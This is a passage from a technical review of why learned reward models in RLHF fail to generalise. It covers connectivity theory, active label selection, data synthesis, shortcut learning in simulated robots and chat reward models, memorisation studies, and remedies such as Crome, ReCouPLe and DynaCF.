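$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the model could represent, and $\Delta_f$ is the score difference that $f$ gives to a pair. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between $f$ and $g$ on source pairs, and the denominator is the same average on target pairs. The $\inf$ is the lowest value of the ratio over all $f$ and $g$, so connectivity is a worst case. It equals 1 when source and target pairs have the same distribution. It is 0 when two functions agree on every source pair but disagree in the target, in which case no number of source comparisons would distinguish them.

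With high probability, the accuracy of the trained model on target pairs satisfies

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

The first term is the share of target pairs whose margin is at least $k$. In the second term, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ increases, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $\sup$ means that we can choose the threshold $k$ that gives the best guarantee.

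The proof begins with the fact that the model always ranks a pair correctly when the margin is at least $k$ and the model's error is below $k$. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs with margins of $k$ or more, minus the share with errors of $k$ or more. By Markov's inequality, the second share is at most the average squared error divided by $k^2$. Nobody can observe the squared error on the target, but by the definition of connectivity it is at most the squared error on the source divided by $\lambda$. The source error becomes small with enough comparisons, because more comparisons bring the model closer to the lowest possible loss. Since the scores have a fixed limit, the loss is curved enough that a function with nearly the lowest loss must also have nearly the right score differences.

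Suppose that 90 per cent of target pairs have margins of at least 1 and that $DC/\lambda$ is 0.05. With $k = 1$, the model gets at least 85 per cent right. If the connectivity is a tenth as large, the guarantee for the same $k$ falls to 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In practice nobody knows the constants, so the formula can't predict a real model's accuracy. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model can represent the true scoring function. It is useful for showing how margins, coverage and the number of labels trade off.

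### Two features that always differ together

Suppose a reward model scores a response by its length and its correctness, each with its own weight. In every training pair, one response is longer and correct and the other is shorter and wrong. If each feature differs by 1, the difference between the two responses is always $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, depending on which comes first. The covariance matrix of these differences, and its eigenvalues, are

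$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{eigenvalues } 2 \text{ and } 0.$$

Each eigenvalue here measures how much the training pairs vary along one direction. It is 2 for the direction in which length and correctness rise together, and 0 for the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

A model with weight 2 on length and 0 on correctness gives the preferred response a probability of 0.88 in every training pair, and so does a model with weight 0 on length and 2 on correctness. More training pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them, however many were added. But if the target contains a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the length model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.12, and the correctness model gives it 0.88.

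If the correct response is the shorter one in 5 per cent of the training pairs, the matrix becomes

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{eigenvalues } 1.9 \text{ and } 0.1.$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix after rescaling by the same matrix for the target. If length and correctness vary independently in the target, no rescaling is needed, and connectivity rises from 0 to 0.1. The error bound falls from infinity to ten times what balanced training pairs would give. Raising the share of separating pairs from 5 to 10 per cent doubles connectivity and halves the bound. A developer who kept the old mixture would need about four times as many comparisons to halve the bound.

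That is the best argument for treating the failure as missing data. The theory shows which comparisons are needed, and a few of those can help more than a great many others.

Large networks may not behave so well. A model with two weights can fit the unusual pairs only by moving its weights, whereas a large network can memorise them, as may have happened when Clymer and colleagues' model kept preferring short responses. The theory allows for this, since a richer set of functions can lower connectivity but never raise it. A developer can therefore compute connectivity for a simple linear model and treat the result as an upper limit for a larger one. (Which features a network picks up when several would fit is a separate question.)

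### Four datasets and one target

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on real comparisons. They trained each reward model by adding a linear scoring layer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitting only that layer to 10,000 comparisons from one of four datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety; SHP, which comes from Reddit votes; and UltraFeedback. They then evaluated every model on the UltraFeedback test set, which they had relabelled with Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model.

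| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither margins nor connectivity alone explains how the datasets rank. SHP beats both safety-heavy datasets by about 4 points despite having the narrowest margins. UltraFeedback is less well connected than SHP but beats it by nearly 4 points, apparently because its margins are wider. We would expect this from the bound, since wide margins don't help if the errors are large, and small errors still flip nearly tied pairs.

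Four datasets are very few for testing a theory with two quantities, and some of the results fit it badly. PKU-SafeRLHF has a narrower margin than HH-RLHF and about a quarter of its connectivity, but did no worse. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be close to 1 but came out below 0.001, probably because the measure takes the worst of thousands of directions in a finite sample. The connectivity figures are therefore better read as a ranking. The margins come from the trained models, because nobody knows the true ones. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what rules. If Reddit voters and safety annotators disagree with Skywork-Reward-V2 about which response is better, accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to coverage.

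The researchers ran a cleaner test on synthetic data, where they knew the true scores. They varied how strongly the rejected responses were skewed towards very bad or very good ones. Connectivity was about 4 near the middle of the range and below 0.04 at both ends. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Adjusting the comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

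### Choosing which comparisons to label

If labels are scarce, a developer can use the partly trained model to help choose the next pairs for people to judge. This is called active learning, and the methods differ mainly in how they define an informative pair.

One common criterion for choosing which pair of responses to label is information gain. The developer draws several reward models that all fit the labels so far, and looks for a pair on which each model is confident but the models disagree. Suppose half of them give response A a probability of 0.95 of being preferred and half give it 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the label has one bit of uncertainty, while each model on its own has only 0.29 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.71 bits. If every model gives 0.5, the average is again 0.5, but the expected gain is zero because the label would not help distinguish between the models.

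The hard part is getting those several models without training each one separately. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks uncertainty only within a small subspace of the network's weights. It updates that uncertainty after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other ways of estimating uncertainty with the same number of labels, and ran much faster.

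Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to criteria that look only at how uncertain a score difference is. If the estimate is 3 give or take 2, the interval runs from 1 to 5, and the winner is already clear. If it is 0.2 give or take 0.5, the interval is much narrower but includes zero. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D_t(z) - \big|\hat{\theta}_t^{\top} z\big|$$

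where $z$ describes the pair, $\hat{\theta}_t^{\top} z$ is the current estimate of its score difference, and $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the interval. The two pairs above get $-1$ and $0.3$, so the rule asks about the near-tie.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width alone. They consider $d$ unrelated directions, where the true difference in one direction is a small number $\epsilon$. The width-only rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 directions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

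On HH-RLHF, with human labels in batches of 50, their rule beat random selection and four other methods on held-out accuracy, averaged over 50 runs. They also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight responses. When two other reward models judged these picks, those made with their rule did better than those of all five alternatives, though some confidence intervals included zero.

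In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) trained a very small reward model, based on a language model with 70 million parameters, using labels from another reward model instead of human annotators. Active selection raised accuracy from 56.1 to 59.7 per cent with 1,400 labels, and from 54.9 to 63.5 per cent with 3,500.

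These gains are uncertain. Both come from the best of five settings, and the worst setting gave gains of 1.6 and 3.8 points. The larger experiment was run only once, and its baseline did slightly worse with two and a half times as many labels, which suggests that the results are noisy.

Random selection sometimes does as well or better. Cercola and colleagues point out that the 2017 work that introduced RLHF in its modern form selected the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and that this made performance worse on some tasks. In a test with synthetic data, Zhao and Jun mixed 60 easy pairs, which varied in many directions, with 40 near-ties that all varied along one direction. A simpler and widely used rule, which selects the pair with the predicted difference nearest to zero, used its labels on the near-ties. As a result, the model learned little about the other directions,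 which is the same kind of gap as in the two-feature example. The rule did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection.

In both papers' language-model experiments, the test pairs came from the same kind of prompts and responses as the training pairs. The experiments show that good selection makes each label more useful in a familiar situation, but they did not test whether a few dozen well-chosen labels can repair a model after a sudden change, which is the case that matters most here.

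### Wide margins or near-ties

Zhao and Jun's advice to label near-ties is compatible with the finding that wide margins make learning easier. A label's usefulness depends on how uncertain the model still is. When a target pair has a wide margin, the model can rank it correctly even if its scores are somewhat off, so the pair may not need a label of its own.

The right goal is still disputed. Zhao and Jun want every pair ranked correctly and count each mistake equally, but a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses loses little if it ranks two almost equally good ones in the wrong order.

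Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a way of choosing training pairs that favours wide margins. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best, which is then paired with either a random one of the others or the worst. With $N = 2$ this is an ordinary comparison. In a simplified version, where the rejected response is drawn independently, they prove that margins grow in proportion to $N$. But connectivity shrinks as $N$ grows, because almost every comparison involves a top response and hardly any compare middling responses with each other.

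Comparisons with wider margins should work better when labels are scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ responses generated for each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$, but required twice as many generated responses in total. In synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, $N = 2$ outperformed $N = 8$ by up to 10 per cent, though no such reversal appeared on UltraFeedback.

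The method needs a quarter as many labels, but each label means choosing the best of 16 options. Pukdee and colleagues count that choice as four pairwise comparisons, using a knockout tournament, but a knockout among 16 has four rounds and 15 matches. At 15 judgements each, 2,048 labels take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times the 8,192 of the ordinary method. The method saves effort only if people can pick the best of many at a glance, which they perhaps can with images but probably can't with long written answers. In the experiment a reward model did the choosing, so human effort didn't matter.

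### Making pairs without new labels

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) produce extra training pairs from the labels they already have, without writing new text. Their method, LENS, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally.

1. The language model turns each preferred and rejected response into an embedding.
2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and to reconstruct it. An extra term in its training pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
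3. The method adds random noise to the compressed versions, keeps the most plausible results, and expands them back into embeddings.
4. New "preferred" embeddings are matched with "rejected" ones, and a small scoring network trains on the originals and the new pairs together.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled pairs. They had the reward model choose the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, then averaged the scores that a separate, stronger reward model gave its choices. On HH-RLHF, this average rose from 1.43 without synthetic data to 1.86 with twice the data, 1.94 with four times and 2.20 with eight times. On a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 0.78 to 1.48. In the best text-based alternative, a language model writes more responses and a reward model labels them. That method scored 1.93 on HH-RLHF and 1.23 on the summaries. With 100 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, synthesis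 that quadrupled the data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

The autoencoder matters, because adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, and sampling new embeddings from a simple bell curve lowered the HH-RLHF score to 0.94. The amount of noise matters too, because Tao and colleagues' proof that a synthetic pair keeps its original order applies only when the noise and the reconstruction error are small compared with the margin.

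LENS probably does not fill gaps in coverage. In the two-feature example, adding a little independent noise to length and correctness would raise the zero eigenvalue above zero, and connectivity would appear to improve. But each new pair inherits its label from an old one, so the new pairs add no information about whether length or correctness matters. The noise only pushes the model towards weighting both equally, which may or may not be right. The main tests also use only the datasets that supplied the training pairs. LENS looks like a good way to get more out of few labels when the situation is stable, but there is less reason to expect it to help much after a change.

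### Covering as much as possible

Developers with larger budgets can try to cover almost everything in advance. Liu and colleagues did this for Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), a family of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. They assembled 40 million comparisons, used labels verified by people to guide language models in curating the rest, and selected 26 million for training. The models achieved the best results of their time on seven benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues credit to the curation as well as the quantity of the data. Wang and colleagues had also found that more data helped, though not clearly on matters of taste.

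The success of Skywork-Reward-V2 has led researchers to use it in evaluating other work. Pukdee and colleagues used it to label the test pairs in their four-dataset comparison and to choose the best responses in their later experiments, and Zhao and Jun used it as one of their two judges. Tao and colleagues' stronger reward model was also from the Skywork series. In much of this work, "accuracy" therefore means agreement with one developer's reward models. A method that brings a model's preferences closer to theirs counts as an improvement, whether or not people share those preferences.

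### If nobody knows the target

One objection is that connectivity is defined relative to a target, which a developer facing an abrupt change doesn't know beforehand. Pukdee and colleagues concede that their analysis of how to design the data assumes the true scoring function is known, when that function is what the developer wants to learn. They say that how to improve connectivity in practice is an open question.

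Connectivity doesn't depend on labels, because the covariance matrices need only prompts and responses, which are available as soon as people use the system in the new situation. A developer could compare the new pairs with the old, find the directions in which the training data varied least, and collect the first few labels along those directions. None of these studies has tried this after a real shift, but Karouzos and colleagues' results with unlabelled news prompts suggest that such prompts are useful.

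Partial knowledge of the target can help too. To separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues recommend generating plenty of mediocre responses, because the margin between two responses grows with the share of generated responses that fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. For mathematics problems, the researchers had advised concentrating on nearly correct solutions, but accuracy improved when they included fewer responses from the middle of the score range. They attribute this to the language model's responses already being too good.

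Neither reply works when the pairs stay the same but the preferences change. The new chief executive who now wants direct frameworks may ask the same questions as before and see the same kinds of answer. The source and target matrices are then identical and connectivity is a perfect 1, but the model is still wrong. A coverage check can't detect this error. Only new labels from her can reveal it, so missing data is still part of the problem.

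### If people cannot label the comparison reliably

The other objection is that some comparisons remain uninformative however many labels a developer buys. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is large but hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle error is an example of the hidden kind. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

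$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in value that a person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is any habitual leaning, such as a taste for a familiar format. If $\beta$ is near zero and there is no such leaning, people split about evenly even when $\Delta^*$ is large, and a Bradley–Terry model reads the split as a tie.

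The number of labels needed to find out which response is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, so halving the attention $\beta$ quadruples the labels needed, and with no attention, no number is enough. Choices alone can't separate $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\Delta^*$, because many combinations of the three produce the same choice percentages.

Uneven attention can put two options in the wrong order even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose that A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank B first. More labels of the same kind only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong ranking.

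Xing finds cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The cycles are too large to be sampling noise, and no set of scores can reproduce them. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would pooling voters with different tastes.

One reply is to improve each label. More time, reference material or help with checking facts can raise $\beta$ for the pairs where it is low, and a single careful comparison may then be worth dozens of quick ones. Active selection is no substitute for this, as Xing notes, and it could make matters worse, because a rule that selects near-ties can't distinguish a true tie from a hidden difference. It may therefore keep sending annotators back to the pairs they are least able to judge. The other reply is to label only what people can check and rely on generalisation for the rest, but such generalisation often failed on Clymer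 and colleagues' probing shifts.

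## Second view: the model learned features that only accompany what people prefer

The second view is that reward models learn shortcuts, such as length, formatting and the manner of a particular chatbot. These features often accompany the preferred response and are easier to detect than accuracy or usefulness. This would explain why a model learns the wrong rule and keeps it when the data contain exceptions, whereas gaps in the comparisons explain only how two rules can fit the same data. A model that relies on shortcuts predicts well as long as they accompany what people care about. More comparisons from the same source mostly show the same pattern, so on this view they can't fix the problem.

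### Learned rewards in games and robotics

Simulated tasks give the clearest demonstrations, because the researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. They trained the reward model on the true rewards instead of comparisons, which should have been easier to learn from. On ordinary play its outputs closely matched the true reward, but it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. The two rules gave the same outputs in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the model output about 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it output about 0 for an agent that had just reached one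 of the two.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display, and its outputs became noisy when the researchers removed the display. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied most on the ball's position.

These broken outputs did less damage than one might expect. On a grid with two goals, an agent trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The model's output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still scored higher than missing it. In Seaquest without the display, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward was a poor substitute even before the change. A shortcut does serious harm when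 it scores worse outcomes above better ones. Michaud and colleagues give the example of an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it, and an agent trained on their reward model would go straight to that object.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found harmful shortcuts in simulated robots. They recorded an expert policy attempting each task with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the true reward to judge which of two attempts was better. Pairing 324 attempts in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on a reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

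| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training can't explain these failures. The reaching arm folded up and spun. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the recorded attempts, and the spinning arm moved much faster than the arm had in those attempts. The feeding robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. The signed difference, unlike the distance, keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

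Tien and colleagues found that removing distractors, which are features that play no part in the true reward, greatly improved reaching. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing them did not help feeding, where the model had misused a relevant feature. Hiding relevant features was also harmful. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

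The researchers simulated several imperfect annotators, including one who flipped a tenth of the labels and one who chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the cases where the researchers counted errors, the second annotator mislabelled only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did far worse than policies trained with perfect labels, even though the reward model's test accuracy was just as high.

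More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent in feeding, but only from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent in reaching and from 0 to 1.3 per cent in scratching. On a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough to make the learned reward roughly right. More data can therefore correct a shortcut if the shortcut and the real reason occasionally predict different preferences, as they probably did in the feeding data.

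### What reward models memorise

Nobody has the true reward for human conversations. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, instead looked for comparisons that a reward model gets right only if it has trained on them. Their measure is counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in the training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

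Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the person made. If $p$ averages 0.9 for models that trained on a pair and 0.3 for models that did not, the pair's CM is 0.6, and the models that trained on it have memorised it. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.85, CM is 0.05, and the models would have predicted the choice without training on the pair.

To estimate the two averages, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. The researchers kept or removed all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from their remaining choices.

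They did this for two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, taken from conversations by about 1,400 people from 38 countries. On the first turn, each person rated up to four answers from 1 to 100, each written by a different language model from a pool of 21. The model with the top-rated answer then wrote all the answers on later turns. The English-language part of COMMUNITY that they used has 137,000 pairs, from about 770 people in India and the United States. On every turn, people picked the best of four answers, all written by the same Llama model.

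The reward models were small, built on the billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and the researchers trained them for longer than a developer would, to bring out memorisation. Accuracy on held-out data was best after one pass through the training data, at 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63 and 69 per cent by the third and last pass. To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described the responses by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and models. A small neural network that predicted CM from these features explained 39 per cent of the variation in CM on PRISM and 33 per cent on COMMUNITY.

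The researchers found that the reward models memorised easy pairs. The models did better on training pairs when the gap between a person's ratings of the two answers was wider, but on held-out pairs the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. A good reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the subtle ones. On PRISM, the training loss may be partly responsible, because it included a term based on the rating gap. COMMUNITY provides better evidence, because the pattern appeared there even though the loss had no such term. But people there gave no ratings, so the researchers had to infer the gaps from prompts that several people had answered.

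The reward models also learned to recognise which language model wrote a response. On PRISM, the identity of that model was the strongest predictor of memorisation, although the reward models never saw the names and had to infer them from style. Their ranking of the 21 language models was close to the users' ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. When someone preferred the answer of a usually unpopular model, the reward models' accuracy fell moderately if the pair was in the training data and severely if it was not. Judging quality by style works while the same 21 models write the answers, but it offers no guidance about a new model and may mislead if that model writes like an unpopular old one.

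All the answers in COMMUNITY came from one model, so the reward models could not use style to identify the writer. They still had trouble predicting held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. These people's English and topics did not differ noticeably from other people's, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a by-product of how the dataset was assembled. But these people may like different answers from other people, in which case the models lacked examples of their preferences and the problem would be coverage.

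Finally, the reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance. On PRISM, the average effect of length and complexity features was more than twice as large on held-out pairs as on training pairs. When people preferred a shorter answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred answer was often very short, sometimes a single word.

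This last result most clearly distinguishes the second view from the first. PRISM contained the kind of pairs that would correct the simple model in the two-feature example, but the reward models learned those pairs as exceptions and still scored longer responses higher everywhere else.

The estimates are noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair, and the analysis finds associations, not causes. A check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs found the same features, with slightly more memorisation and hardly any improvement on held-out pairs. This provides little evidence about the far larger reward models now in use, and Wang and colleagues' models relied less on length as training went on.

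### Training the shortcut away

One remedy is to add comparisons in which only the relevant qualities differ. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that should decide between answers to a question, such as factual accuracy. Their method, Crome, then has the language model rewrite an answer to make it better or worse on one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair in which the better answer is known.

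Crome also needs pairs that teach the reward model what to ignore. It takes two answers and places them under an unrelated question, with a tie as the label. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and it is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. One answer may still be longer or better formatted than the other, but since neither addresses the question, the model must learn to give no credit for that. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features. The same two answers get a winner under their own question and a tie under another, so the reward model also has to use the prompt, which ordinary reward models often neglect.

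Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewording an answer and labelling the two versions a tie, but they point out that a change of style can easily alter the content, which would make the label wrong. Methods that penalise different scores for paraphrases also assume that rewording preserves the content. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on a standard benchmark, and every way of making ties worked better than having none.

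Another remedy is to ask people why they chose as they did. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, apply this to simulated robots with a method called ReCouPLe. A neural network turns each recorded behaviour into a vector $\phi$, and a frozen language model turns the stated reason, say "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

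$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

If $\phi = (3, 4)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$, the part along the reason is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 4)$. Training requires the first part to predict the choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainders of the two behaviours to contribute equally to the reward, so that they can't account for the choice.

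In the main test, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some training tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. Using opposite colours across training tasks probably matters as much as giving reasons. In a single task, the network could satisfy the training loss by encoding colour along the direction for "larger". It can't do so when the same reason goes with a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another, so reasons seem to work here by linking tasks whose colour shortcuts conflict.

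Reasons also make each label more informative, which helps when labels are few. On the colour-swapped picking task, the stricter version was 82.0 per cent accurate with 1,000 comparisons per task and 91.3 per cent accurate with 2,000. Models that did not separate features in this way improved only slightly with more comparisons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was still 78.3 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for an ordinary single-task model. These reasons were generated automatically from the known reward, and real people may leave out their reason or give the wrong one.

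A cheaper approach keeps the existing comparisons and changes how much each one counts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use fixed rules to make plainer versions of each preferred answer, with less formatting or padding but the same content. During training they repeatedly check how far the score gap over the rejected answer moves when a plainer version takes the original's place. The weight of the comparison is

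$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty for plainer versions that lose to the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 2.0. If its plainer version leads by 1.9, the comparison keeps 90 per cent of its weight. If the plainer version leads by 1.2, the weight drops to 20 per cent.

The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hardest comparisons was 38.5 per cent, lower than with no reweighting at all. Reweighting also adds no information, so if every comparison contained the same shortcut to the same degree, all the weights would fall equally and the model would learn much the same thing as it would without reweighting.

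A method that removes a shortcut should help more on a shifted test than on an ordinary one. The table compares each method with plain Bradley–Terry training or, for Crome, with a plain model that compares two answers directly.

| Method | Ordinary test: plain | Ordinary test: with method | Shifted test: plain | Shifted test: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | 80.6% | 85.2% | 60.0% | 67.9% |
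| ReCouPLe | 95.3% | 99.3% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| DynaCF | 91.3% | 91.1% | 41.3% | 50.0% |

Crome uses RewardBench, a standard collection of labelled comparisons, and an altered copy with paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant additions. ReCouPLe uses the picking task before and after the colour swap. DynaCF uses the easy and hard parts of another benchmark, RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to the better response in the hard part.

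All three methods help more where the shortcut fails, but the gains need some discounting. More than half of Crome's 7.9-point gain on the altered test also appears on the ordinary one, so much of it is general improvement. An earlier method that borrows answers from other questions, without any rubric, had already reached 64.7 per cent on the altered test. DynaCF raised its reward model from below chance to exactly chance, and a larger model from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The colour swap gave the clearest improvement, in the setting where the researchers had planted the shortcut and supplied true reasons. Even there, with four tasks instead of two, the stricter version scored 86.0 per cent at pulling a cube, compared with 90.7 for the plain model.

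### Finding the shortcut in a finished model

Developers often use reward models that someone else trained. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to detect unreliable features in such a model and correct its scores without retraining it. The researchers start with pairs of answers that the model ranks correctly and alter them until the ranking flips. One method uses a language model to reword the parts of the answers to which the score is most sensitive. Another adds a warning that the better answer may be harmful or misleading, and a note that the worse one is helpful and safe.

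The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable feature. A classifier trained on a Skywork reward model's raw activations correctly distinguished reworded pairs from originals 50.9 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's features was correct 94.6 per cent of the time. These figures are for harmlessness comparisons, and the advantage was smaller on TruthfulQA.

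Detecting a flipped ranking was easier than correcting it. A small learned correction to the scores restored the right order in 81.3 per cent of the pairs with added notes, but in only 20.5 per cent of the reworded pairs. By construction, all of these pairs were ranked wrongly beforehand, so tossing a coin would have fixed half of them. On TruthfulQA, the same correction restored 92.3 per cent of the pairs with added notes and 51.7 per cent of the reworded ones. An added phrase concentrates its effect in a few of the autoencoder's features, whereas rewording makes small changes to many.

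### Who decides what is irrelevant

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* treats the added warning as a change that preserves meaning, but a reader could reasonably trust an answer less if it warns that it may be misleading. A reward model corrected to ignore such warnings would be worse for that reader. Every remedy described so far has the same difficulty, because each relies on a judgement about which changes should matter. A language model makes that judgement in Crome, the person giving the reason makes it in ReCouPLe, and whoever wrote the rules for plainer versions makes it in DynaCF.

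People sometimes prefer an answer because of its length or style. A cook with floury hands may want numbered steps, and someone who asks for a capital city may want one word. A reward model that ignored style would be worse at predicting the choices of the judges in Wang and colleagues' tests who cared about it. Liu and colleagues, who designed DynaCF, accept that preferring a longer or better formatted answer is not always a shortcut. They suggest checking whether the model still prefers the answer when the formatting is removed. But if someone chose an answer because of its formatting, the model's preference ought to weaken without it. DynaCF would then give less weight to a comparison from which the model had learned the right thing.

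*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method designed to find the irrelevant features during training without being told what they are. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from the first alone. A small extra network, called an adversary, is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. A penalty also limits how much information the first part can hold.

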